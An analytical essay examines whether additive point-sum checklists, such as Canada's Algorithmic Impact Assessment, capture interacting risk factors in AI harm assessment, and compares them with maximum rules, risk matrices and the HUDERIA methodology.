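# Do simple additive checklists capture interaction effects in AI harm assessment?

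## What a point sum measures and what an interaction is

An AI impact assessment is a structured review of the harm an AI system may do, which organisations usually carry out before they put the system to use. Many assessments are scored checklists. An assessor answers questions about the system, each answer carries points, and their sum corresponds to a risk level. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, trace the method back to a 1928 score for parole violations and give good reasons for its survival. People can do the arithmetic without a computer, see how much a changed answer matters, and overrule the result in an informed way.

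The total matters because rules depend on it. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, for example, it determines which of four sets of safeguards a federal department must apply. If the total is too low, the system goes into service with weaker safeguards than it needs.

Suppose a benefits system makes more mistakes about people with unusual work histories, no official reviews its decisions, and claimants have no quick way to appeal. Each problem might be tolerable alone, but together they could leave someone without income for months. A checklist that adds a few points for each may not reflect that difference. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues for assessing AI through scenarios in which risk factors interact, and adapts a model from climate-risk research to do so. This is an argument about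 how assessment should work. How much harm adding points actually misses is a separate, empirical question.

### From answers to a level

Each question or risk factor on the checklist is an item, and the number of points it can contribute is its weight. When *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) examined the Canadian weights, particularly vulnerable clients added 3 points and new or worsened barriers for people with disabilities added 4. A score is a point sum if the points for each answer stay the same whatever the other answers are. Vulnerable clients then add 3 points whether the system schedules appointments or stops payments. Cut-offs divide the totals into levels.

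Weights come from judgement or from recorded outcomes. A panel of experts chose the weights for CHADS2, a medical score for the risk of stroke, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days* includes a score for patients facing vascular surgery that is based on outcomes. Statisticians fitted a regression model, divided each coefficient by the smallest one and rounded. Diabetes and surgery on the aorta and iliac arteries each got 1 point, and a raised blood marker of heart strain got 3. AI assessors cannot yet derive weights from outcomes, because no known study has compared an AI impact score with later harm.

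Adding is also the practical choice for a long list. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that methods which multiply their factors tend to use two or three, while additive methods use more. A checklist of 65 questions contains 2,080 pairs, and setting an extra weight for each pair by hand would be impractical.

When a checklist adds up points, a low score on one item can offset a high score on another. This is called compensation, and it also happens with averages. For example, nine perfect safety results and one complete failure average 90%. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for grading AI models that partly addresses this by letting users count only a model's worst response on each test item. But the tool then averages those worst responses across a group of items, so good results on some items can still hide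 a bad result on another. Compensation is a different problem from interaction, because it can cause trouble even when every factor acts independently.

### Two factors together

An interaction exists when the effect of one factor on harm depends on whether another is present. Suppose 1% of AI systems of some kind cause serious harm within a year. The figure is 4% among systems with factor A alone and 5% among systems with factor B alone. What figure should one expect among systems with both?

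One answer adds the excess risks. A adds 3 percentage points to the 1% baseline and B adds 4, so together they should give 1 + 3 + 4 = 8%. The other answer multiplies the risk ratios. A makes harm four times as likely and B five times, so together they should make it twenty times as likely, which is 20%. Both answers are valid, but they rest on different ideas of what it means for two factors to act separately, which statisticians call the additive and multiplicative scales.

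VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give a measure for each:

- additive interaction = joint risk − risk with A alone − risk with B alone + baseline risk
- multiplicative interaction = (joint risk × baseline risk) ÷ (risk with A alone × risk with B alone)

Zero on the first measure means no interaction, and so does one on the second. The table applies both to some possible outcomes.

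| Neither factor | A alone | B alone | Both | Additive measure | Multiplicative measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 8% | 0 points | 0.4 |
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 12% | +4 points | 0.6 |
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 20% | +12 points | 1 |
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 40% | +32 points | 2 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 20% | +19 points | 20 |

The pattern in the second row, where the joint risk is more than the sum and less than the product, occurs in real data. In VanderWeele and Knol's main example, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.5% for people with both exposures. Adding would give about 1.5% for the last group, and multiplying would give about 5.8%.

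VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying "these risks interact" without naming the scale therefore tells readers only that both risks matter.

The additive scale usually deserves more attention in decisions about safeguards because it measures differences in the number of cases. If the lung cancer figures reflect cause and effect, protecting 1,000 smokers from asbestos would prevent about 35 cancers, and protecting 1,000 non-smokers would prevent fewer than six. Choosing by risk ratio would wrongly put non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by 4.7.

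The effects of two risk factors can multiply even when neither factor influences the other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that needs two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, and another raises the chance of the second fivefold. The overall risk rises from 0.01% to 0.02% with the first exposure, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both, a tenfold increase that equals the product of the two separate effects. Many AI harms could have this structure. If a harm requires a wrong output and a human reviewer who misses it, anything that makes errors more common multiplies with anything that makes reviewers less careful. A multiplicative pattern is therefore a reasonable first guess when factors act on different steps towards the same harm, but confirming it requires data.

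### When neither factor matters alone

In the last row of the table, neither factor alone raises the risk, but the two together raise it to 20%. Redundant safeguards would produce this pattern. If a human reviewer and an automatic filter each catch the same dangerous outputs, those outputs get through only if both are removed. This is a threshold effect, a sharp change in harm once a factor or set of factors passes a certain level.

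Here the choice of scale makes no difference. Adding two excess risks of zero predicts a 1% risk for the combination, and so does multiplying two risk ratios of one. VanderWeele and Knol use the term pure interaction for cases where a factor has an effect in one group and none in another, and they note that such interactions are present on every scale. Their example is a set of genetic variants that appear to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers. Gut infections come closer to the full threshold pattern. They report that infection with the parasite *Giardia* alone made diarrhoeal disease 1.13 times as likely and rotavirus alone 2.63 times, while the two together made it 10.72 times as likely. Adding the excess risks would predict 2.76 times, and multiplying the risk ratios 2.97.

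An assessor who weights each item by the harm it does alone will give both factors in the pure case a weight of zero, so the dangerous combination will also score zero. The assessor could instead give each factor one point and set the cut-off at two. This works perfectly for a list of two items but less well for a list of twenty, because any other two one-point items also reach the cut-off, including pairs that do no special harm together.

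### Reading the total through a curve

A point sum can be on the multiplicative scale rather than the additive one, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 4 and 5 are 1.39 and 1.61, which add up to 3.00, the natural logarithm of 20. If A carries 1.39 points and B carries 1.61, an assessor who adds the points and then reverses the logarithm gets the twentyfold risk of the multiplicative answer.

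CHADS2 works similarly. In the version that Ustun and Rudin reproduce, totals from 0 to 6 correspond to stroke risks of 1.9%, 2.8%, 4.0%, 5.9%, 8.5%, 12.5% and 18.2%, so each extra point multiplies the risk by nearly 1.5. High blood pressure always adds one point, but that point raises the risk by 0.9 percentage points for a patient with no other item on the list and by 5.7 for a patient with all the others. The fixed weight therefore produces an interaction on the additive scale, which appears when totals are converted to risks.

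Many scores use a slightly different curve, the logistic one, where risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)) and the total includes a constant that sets the baseline. The points are then logarithms of odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it does not. For factors A and B this gives a joint risk of 17.8%, compared with 20% from risk ratios. The gap between the two methods is small when harm is rare and widens as harm becomes common. The vascular surgery score follows a logistic curve, and its totals from 0 to 5 correspond to risks from 2.49% to 49.10%.

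It matters which quantity the logarithm applies to. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had AI judges grade eleven language models' answers from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliability. They subtract each grade from one, multiply the four results and subtract the product from one, as engineers do to find the chance that at least one of several parts fails. The logarithm of that product is a sum. Applied to factors A and B, with the baseline counted only once, the same formula gives a joint risk of 7.9%, close to the additive answer. *SHARP* describes the formula as amplifying harms that occur together, but two grades of 0.5 combine to 0.75, less than their sum. On the logarithmic scale, each kind of harm adds the same amount whatever the other three are, as in any point sum. The paper does state that its results are for comparing models and are not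 calibrated probabilities.

So a point sum can represent factors that multiply, provided that its users convert the total to a risk with the right curve. They will misjudge the risk if they treat the total as proportional to it. For example, if the logarithmic weights are rounded to 6 points for A and 7 for B, a system with both scores 13, nearly double the score of a system with B alone, but its true risk is four times as high (20% against 5%). A second problem is harder to fix. If the joint risk is really 40%, or if it follows the threshold pattern, points that fit each factor alone will give the wrong answer for the pair even on the logarithmic scale. The assessor then needs an extra term for the combination, or a different rule.

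### Ranking, estimating and sorting

How much a missed interaction matters depends on what people use the score for. They may use it to rank systems so that the riskiest get attention first, to estimate each system's risk, or to sort systems into levels that carry different duties. Most impact assessments are meant for sorting systems into levels.

In statistics, discrimination means how well a score ranks cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain its usual measure, the AUC, as the probability that a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In their example, a model for ovarian cancer has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its predicted risks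 by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the level at which doctors advise advanced surgery.

Calibration is how closely estimated risks match actual outcomes. Among cases with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should turn out badly. Poor calibration can put cases on the wrong side of a cut-off even when the model ranks them well. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of heart disease risk, using a cut-off of 20% risk to select men for treatment. The first model, with an AUC of 0.771, selected 110 of every 1,000 men. The second, with an AUC of 0.776, overestimated risk and selected 206.

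Now suppose that A and B together really bring a risk of 40%, and that a score which multiplies their separate effects gives 20%. The score still ranks the four kinds of system correctly, since systems with both factors have the highest risk either way, but its estimate for them is half the true risk. Whether it sorts them into the right level depends on the cut-off. At 10% they are still rated high, but at 30% they are placed one level too low and don't get the safeguards meant for them. If a third factor, C, brings a risk of 25% on its own, the ranking is wrong too, because the score places systems with C alone above systems with A and B.

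If systems with both A and B are rare, however, the AUC will hardly change, since few of the pairs it compares include one. The average predicted risk may also stay close to the average observed risk. A score can therefore do well on both measures and still be badly wrong about the combination an assessor most needs to catch. The direct check is to compare predicted and observed risk for every combination of answers, a standard that Van Calster and colleagues call utopian. They advise modellers to add interaction terms only with a large sample, because a model with too many terms for its data starts to fit noise.

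## How Canada's assessment turns answers into an impact level

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is probably the best-known official tool that scores automated decision systems by adding points. Federal departments must complete the assessment and publish it before launching any system that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them. In the current version, the answers to 65 questions about risks add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The answers to 41 questions about safeguards add up to a separate mitigation score of at most 77, which can lower the raw score but not raise it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the tool, divides the risk questions into six areas.

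| Area | Examples of what it covers | Questions | Maximum points | Share of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, groups served | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, difficulty of explaining outputs | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | Type of decision, such as benefits or licences | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
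| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; reversibility | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security class | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. In points, Level II starts at about 43, Level III at about 86 and Level IV at about 128. The exact thresholds depend on rounding, because the published bands leave gaps. For instance, 43 points is 25.4%, which falls between Levels I and II.

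The table lists the main duties for each impact level under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it read in April 2023.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and public documentation | Notice and public documentation |
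| Human role | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation only | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Officials have since amended the directive. The Government of Canada's draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the four levels but added notice to clients and basic staff training at Level I.

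The requirements increase most between Levels II and III. At Level II, a system can refuse someone a benefit without a human involved in the decision. At Level III, a human has to make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, has to approve the system. If a system belongs in Level III but scores in Level II, the people it affects get neither protection.

### Each answer carries its own weight

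The Government of Canada develops the tool's code, *aia-eia-js*, in public. According to the README, each answer's name includes its weight. An answer named "item1-3" adds 3 points and one named "item2-0" adds none, so the tool works by adding up points. Neither the README nor the official scoring rules mention extra points for a combination of answers, or an answer that sets the impact level directly.

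Branching questions do let the designers give a combination of factors its own weight, provided that one factor is a follow-up to the other. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the full wording of the questions, including follow-ups that appear only after certain answers. For example, a department that says its algorithm will keep learning while in use must then say whether it has a way to monitor the changes. Only those departments get the second question, so its points can apply specifically to algorithms that keep learning without monitoring.

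It can also hide a risk. Departments must say whether they have assessed the system for new barriers to people with disabilities, and only those that have are asked whether it will create such barriers. A department that hasn't done the assessment may get points for that, but it can't get points for any barriers the system will create.

Links between distant parts of the questionnaire are rare, and none connects the three problems in the earlier example of the benefits system. Unrepresentative data would count under Data and full automation under Impact. The missing appeal process would not count as a risk, because the question about it belongs to the mitigation score, where the department would only fail to earn some points.

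### Severe effects at Level II

Suppose a system gets every available point for Impact and none anywhere else. Its decisions are irreversible, their effects are permanent, and the effects on people's rights, health and income are all very high. The total is 52 points, or 30.8%, which is Level II. Adding the maximum for Decision brings the total to 60 points, or 35.5%, and adding the maximum for Project as well brings it to 82 points, or 48.5%, which is still Level II.

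In the reverse case, a system would get every point for Data, System and Algorithm and none for Project, Decision and Impact. It would score 87 points, or 51.5%, which would put it in Level III.

No real system would score like these limiting cases, because a system with severe effects on people also uses data about them, and in the previous version even the mildest answers to some data questions added a point. A system with maximum Impact and Decision scores needs about 27 of the remaining 109 points to reach Level III, and ordinary answers about data could supply most of those. It would need roughly 69 to reach Level IV, so a department with tidy data and a simple algorithm could stay below that level no matter how much damage its decisions might do.

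The first limiting case also conflicts with the official description of the levels. In the directive's 2023 text, Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible and perpetual. The first system fits that description, but its score puts it in Level II. An older page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. The current page adds the system's operating context and the risk from its data, and the 2024 draft of the directive similarly rewrote the level descriptions. The new wording is closer to what the sum measures, but it still gives no guidance on a system with very high effects and low-risk data, so the score alone determines that system's level.

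### The deduction for safeguards

Safeguards change the level through a single rule. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw impact score, and otherwise it takes off nothing. The maximum is 77 points and 80% of that is 61.6, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction and one with 62 gets the full 15%.

A system with a raw score of 98, or 58.0%, is at Level III. If it also has 62 safeguard points, its score falls to 83.3, or 49.3%, which puts it at Level II. The 62nd point therefore removes the duty to have a human make the final decision. The same can happen with any raw score from 87 to 99. At the other boundaries, the deduction lowers systems with raw scores between 44 and 49 to Level I, and those with raw scores between 129 and 149 to Level III. With the deduction, a system reaches Level IV only if its raw score is at least about 150,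 nearly 90% of the maximum.

The deduction does not depend on whether the safeguards address the risks that produced the score. In the previous version of the questionnaire, departments earned 2 points for keeping a log of changes to the model and 1 for consulting other parts of the federal government. These are sensible practices, but they don't make an irreversible decision reversible. If such answers bring a department to the threshold, the department still takes 15% off all its risk points, including those for irreversibility.

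A department can also reach the required mitigation score without important safeguards. In that same version, a department with no process for challenging decisions and no means of human override would have lost 5 of the 46 mitigation points then available. It could still have scored 41, above the 37 it needed. The directive requires departments to offer recourse at every impact level, so this department would be breaking the rules, but its score would not show that.

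In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero objects that officials chose both the 80% and the 15% "without any evidence for their value". This is a fair complaint about the documentation, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong, and any system of levels needs cutoffs. The sudden jump in the deduction is harder to defend because it would be easy to avoid. If the deduction were 15% multiplied by a department's share of the safeguard points, 61 points would lower the raw score by 11.9% and 62 points would lower it by 12.1%.

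### Answers that nobody knows

Under the official instructions, a department that does not know an answer should "select the lowest score option for the question". This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but incautious for questions about risks, where the lowest-scoring answer describes the least risk.

The 2025 revision allows "unsure" as an answer to some questions, including whether the training data represent the people the system will serve and whether biases in the data could lead to discrimination. Those answers can have their own weights. Other questions, including who collected the training data and whether the algorithm will keep learning, don't have this option.

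Unknown answers are also likely to come in groups. If a supplier keeps its algorithm secret, the department may be unable to answer several questions about how the system works and where its data came from. The system can get points for the secrecy, but each unknown answer counts as the mildest one available. An assessor should be more worried about a system that nobody in the department understands, but it may score lower than a similar system with good documentation.

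Outside reviewers can catch some of these errors. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), they first check the answers against the available evidence to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But only systems at Level II or above need a review, so a system that a wrong answer keeps at Level I can miss being checked by the people most likely to notice the error.

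### The employment insurance example

A published assessment from the employment insurance programme shows how the points add up. When new information arrives about a claim, officials may have to recalculate the benefit. The programme has generated about 300,000 of these tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department trained a machine learning model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to use the model on old claims, close the recalculations that the model predicted would change nothing and let officers concentrate on the rest.

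The department used the previous version of the questionnaire, which had a maximum of 126 points.

| Area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Without the system, the service would not be timely or efficient |
| System | 0 | No scored questions in this version |
| Algorithm | 0 | Neither secret nor difficult to explain |
| Decision | 1 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2); the mildest answer to seven questions about effects (1 each) |
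| Data | 18 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), five smaller items (6) |
| Total | 30 | 23.8% of 126, Level I |

The department also earned 29 of 46 points for safeguards, too few for the deduction. The points for individual answers add up exactly to the two published totals, so there is no sign of a hidden rule for combinations of answers.

Questions about data supplied 18 of the 30 points. A link to other IT systems added 4 points, and using several data sources added another 4. Moving from the mildest to the most severe effect on people's rights would have added only 3, assuming that the five questions about effects on people and the environment carry equal shares of the 20-point maximum Mantelero gives for them.

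The total was also close to the Level II boundary. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had claimed benefits after losing work. The other answer would have added 3 points and brought the total to 33, or 26.2%. That would have put the system in Level II, and the department would have needed an outside review and a notice to clients.

Without that notice, several mild answers look worse together than separately. The department reported that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and said the worst case would be the model marking a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more money. It planned random checks by staff, and officers would do the recalculation if a client asked about the file. But the department also said the system could not give reasons for its outputs, and Level I did not require the department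 to tell clients about the system. People who don't know that a model has closed their recalculation have little reason to ask about it, so that safeguard depends on the notice. The questionnaire doesn't score the missing notice or its effect on that safeguard. The department gives no estimate of how many people might lose money this way.

Two other answers seem to contradict each other, but the sum includes both. The department said the system would connect to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points. It also said the information would be used in a closed system with no connections to any other system, which earned 1 safeguard point. Because the result was Level I, no outside reviewer had to look at these answers.

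### How officials chose the weights

While the assessment was still in development, Corriveau, a government lawyer advising the Secretariat on AI, called scoring "currently our greatest challenge" in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. Corriveau reported that officials had developed two scoring systems, neither of them optimal. The design at that stage gave each answer scores in five categories: effects on people, businesses and communities; effects on government operations; the complexity of the system; data management; and procedural fairness. The current tool uses one raw score for all the risks. Separate scores could have kept severe effects on people visible even when data management was good.

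In Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, officials say the Secretariat decides how many points a question gets by judging its significance relative to the other questions, and that it has adjusted the scoring as it added new ones. That is a reasonable way to start when nobody has data on outcomes, but an outsider cannot tell from it why a particular answer is worth 4 points rather than 2.

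Mantelero makes this complaint in more detail. He finds no explanation of why questions have different ranges of points, or why barriers for people with disabilities counted for more than other kinds of vulnerability. He also argues that the previous version gave too little weight to fundamental rights, at most 20 of 126 points, though he notes that the Project and Data areas also included questions related to rights. More broadly, he objects to any single total, because in law good protection of one right cannot make up for harm to another.

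The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version of the questionnaire, had around 57 questions, and the current one has 106. Between the 126-point version and the present one, the maximum score for System rose from 0 to 17, for Algorithm from 6 to 15, for Data from 44 to 55 and for Impact from 42 to 52. The maximum for Project fell from 27 to 22. Impact's share of the total fell from 33.3% to 30.8%, even though its maximum rose.

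This happens because the levels depend on percentages. Every new question with points raises the maximum, so the points on older questions count for less unless officials raise them too. Four points were 3.2% of the previous maximum and are 2.4% of the current one. The Secretariat kept the same percentage bands, 80% threshold and 15% deduction. An unchanged system could therefore drop to a lower level if the department gives the same answers to the old questions and low-scoring answers to the new ones.

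### What the score is for

The tool's openness is a strength. Departments have to publish their results with the points for each answer, so outsiders can find contradictions like the one in the employment insurance assessment. Anyone can try the questionnaire online, and on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page the Government of Canada invites other organisations to reuse the tool under an open licence. The tool is also quick for an impact assessment. The page for the previous version gives a minimum of 35 minutes, though the current version is larger and presumably takes longer.

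Another advantage of fixed weights is that the same answers always give the same level, so a department that wants lighter duties has to change an answer that it will later publish. Two departments may still interpret a question differently, which user studies can examine, but they cannot negotiate separate scoring rules.

Dawn Hall, one of the officials responsible for the assessment, told Kaye that the scoring is a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. Officials never presented the total as a prediction of harm, so it would be unfair to criticise the tool for failing to estimate probabilities. But the requirements can match the risk only if more dangerous systems generally end up in higher levels. Officials can test this even without data on harm. Corriveau wanted to run as many example systems as possible through the questionnaire to see whether the results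 matched expectations, and officials could include systems whose danger comes mainly from a combination of factors.

A correct level would not solve everything, because the duties depend on the level and not on the reasons for it. A system that reaches Level II because of its data has the same duties as one that reaches it because its decisions are hard to reverse. Departments have also had trouble knowing when they have done enough. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people looked for the standard they had to meet but nobody had developed one, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

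The damage from a wrong level is limited because, whatever the score, departments must consult their lawyers, test their systems, monitor outcomes and offer ways to challenge decisions. A system that scores too low mainly loses the protections that increase with the level, such as outside review, a human final decision and approval by someone senior enough to refuse.

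## How other assessments and audits combine risks

Australia's federal agencies also assess AI systems before using them. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, an official rates the likelihood and severity of harm in each of eight risk categories, then looks up the risk rating for each pair in a grid called a risk matrix. The overall rating is the highest rating in any category (a maximum rule), rather than a sum of points.

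### Taking the worst rating

Under a maximum rule, a low score in one category can't offset a high score in another. The Canadian limiting case, with the worst possible effects on people and no other risk points, was rated Level II of four. A maximum rule would give the same system the top rating, regardless of its data score. To get a lower rating, an agency would have to reduce its worst risk, or both risks if two categories tie for the highest rating.

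Under a maximum rule, smaller risks never accumulate. Suppose each of the eight categories carries a 10% chance of serious harm within a year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one harm occurs is 57%, but the overall rating is the same as for a system with only one of these risks. If the risks also make each other worse, the danger rises further but the rating stays the same. For the earlier factors A and B, with risks of 4% and 5% alone, a point sum would give both factors some weight, but a maximum rule would put the pair at 5% whether the real figure was 8%, 20% or 40%.

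Officials can still account for interactions in their own judgements, before the rule applies. The agency wants them to be clear about the main factors behind each likelihood and consequence. In the benefits system example, frequent errors, missing review and slow appeals all contribute to the same harm, lost income. An official who considers them together could rate that harm as both likely and severe. If the factors fall into different categories, though, the final step cannot combine them.

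Australian officials pick the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree, whereas Canadian departments pick the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. The maximum rule amplifies the Australian caution. If a harmless system has a 5% chance of an inflated rating in each of eight categories, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 34% chance of an inflated overall rating. Those false alarms take up staff time, which has to be weighed against the danger of missing a serious risk.

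Promised safeguards can't lower this first rating either, because the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) defines inherent risk as the risk with only existing standard controls in place. Residual risk is the risk that remains after new safeguards are added. In Canada, by contrast, safeguards can lower the score that sets the level.

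The test for whether Australia's AI policy covers a system is similar to the maximum rule. A system is covered if it meets any one of five conditions, for example if it will materially influence administrative decisions about people or if it uses personal information. Meeting more than one condition has no further effect on coverage.

### Adding likelihood to severity

Every risk matrix combines likelihood and severity, usually by multiplying them. A 1% chance of harm to each of 1,000 people means 10 expected cases, and doubling either the chance or the number of people doubles the result. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, instead chose addition in a proposal it submitted in September 2021 to the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation.

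Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, called the result a risk index number. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* describes how it works:

- severity = gravity of the harm + number of people affected, with a maximum of 6
- risk index number = severity + likelihood, where likelihood has a maximum of 4

Gravity has four levels, so if each level is worth a point, the number of people can add no more than 2.

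Leslie and colleagues let severity outweigh likelihood because, they say, severity is the "predominant factor" in human rights risk. Mantelero objects that they never explain why the ratio should be six to four. Adding the scores does suit their aim, because a longer scale for severity gives it more influence on the sum. If the scores were multiplied instead, the longer scale would not change the ranking, since multiplying every severity score by 1.5 multiplies every result by 1.5.

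The table compares the two methods for four harms, assuming that likelihood runs from 1 to 4.

| Severity | Likelihood | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

Multiplying likelihood by severity ranks the unlikely catastrophe last, while adding them ranks it level with the others. That is a reason to add for anyone who worries that assessors will dismiss catastrophes as improbable. But adding also removes the interaction between likelihood and severity. Moving from the lowest likelihood to the highest raises the sum by 3 points for any harm, but it raises the product by 9 for a harm of severity 3 and by 18 for a harm of severity 6.

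Adding scores could still be right if they behaved like logarithms, as in the stroke score described earlier. The score for the number of people comes close, because its bands change at 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million. Each boundary is ten times the last, so adding points for bands resembles multiplying by the number of people. The likelihood score is less clear. Mantelero quotes the description of one level, at which harm "is possible and may occur", but those words don't indicate whether the next level up means twice the chance or ten times.

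The gravity scale loses a different combination before any scores are added. Each level pairs a degree of harm with a duration, so catastrophic harm is always irreversible and critical harm is always enduring. Mantelero points out that a merely serious harm can also be irreversible, but the scale has no level for it. He also objects to counting the people affected in absolute numbers. If a health service's AI discriminates against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, the harm falls into the lowest band even though it affects the whole group.

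Besides the index, the Turing proposal included a digital form that would use simple conditional rules to generate a report from a team's answers to the first set of questions. The report would direct the team to specific actions for each risk factor the answers revealed. A designer could in principle write these trigger rules for pairs of answers as easily as for single answers.

### What remains of the index

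The Council of Europe adopted its own version on 28 November 2024 and called it HUDERIA, short for an impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) does not require an index number. Teams consider four variables for each possible impact and each affected group:

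- scale, meaning how serious the harm would be
- scope, which includes how many people it would affect and for how long
- reversibility
- probability

Reversibility now stands on its own, so a team can record a harm that is moderate in scale but permanent.

The authorities or the project team decide how to combine the four variables. They may calculate a number, draw up a matrix or write rules. The Council suggests that the method take account of grave harm to a few people as well as mild harm to many. This freedom makes sense for guidance that has to fit dozens of legal systems, but it means that two teams could agree on every fact about an AI system and still give it different risk levels.

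HUDERIA combines risk factors mainly through questions. Teams first look for risk factors by examining where the system will operate, how developers built it, and how its users will run it. The Council of Europe treats these factors as associated with a higher chance of harm, without assuming that they cause it. Teams later consider cumulative effects by asking whether the system could do wider harm alongside others with similar functions, and whether it could reinforce old patterns of discrimination and set off knock-on effects.

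The first of those questions covers an interaction that an assessment of a single system could easily miss. If five agencies buy similar fraud detection software, a person whom one system wrongly flags may be able to go to another agency for help, but not if all five systems make the same mistake. Each agency could honestly report a moderate risk. A HUDERIA team that asks about the other four agencies would at least notice the problem, although the methodology doesn't specify how much the answer should raise the risk level.

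A team can also decide not to build or use a system because it is incompatible with human rights, in which case the rest of the assessment becomes unnecessary.

The first stage of HUDERIA is the context-based risk analysis (COBRA). According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), its Committee of Ministers approved supporting resources for this stage on 25 February 2026. The 2024 methodology had described the planned resources as tools, such as lists of risk factors, sensitive sectors and areas of concern, that could inform teams' analysis. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance, so teams don't have to turn those lists into a number.

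### A separate matrix for each right

Mantelero goes further and rejects any total across rights. His model is for the fundamental rights impact assessment that the European Union's AI Act requires for some high-risk systems. It uses three matrices for each right that a system might affect:

1. The probability of harm and the exposure of the people at risk give the likelihood.
2. The gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome and reverse it give the severity.
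3. Likelihood and severity give the level of risk to that right.

All the ratings are words, from "low" to "very high". Mantelero avoids numbers because discrimination can't be measured the way temperature can. He prefers four levels to five partly because a four-level scale has no middle rating for assessors to default to.

A matrix can represent interactions that a sum can't, because its designer can set each cell separately. With four levels of likelihood and four of severity, it has 16 cells. If the cells held numbers, a sum would determine all 16 from seven values: one starting value and three increases for each variable. Setting the cells separately adds nine more values, which can represent any interaction between the two variables. For example, a designer could rate every catastrophic harm as high even at the lowest likelihood, and let likelihood matter more for milder harms.

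Experts still have to fill in the cells, and Mantelero wants them to adapt the matrix to each case and record their reasons. That allows for context, but it makes ratings from different teams harder to compare. The three matrices together also can't distinguish all 256 combinations of four variables with four levels each, because the last matrix receives only the two summary ratings, for likelihood and severity. For example, a harm may become harder to reverse because it affects so many people that the courts can't handle their claims. Exposure is part of likelihood and effort is part of severity, so this link will show up only if the experts have already raised the rating for effort.

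Mantelero accepts that a composite index across rights is technically possible, but argues against one because the law considers each right independently. Protecting personal data well does not make a discriminatory credit scoring system acceptable. Courts do weigh rights against each other, but this balancing comes after the assessment of each impact. A strong enough competing interest may justify a high impact, but the rating for that impact stays high. Readers can then see what the organisation has decided to accept, which would be much harder to find in an average.

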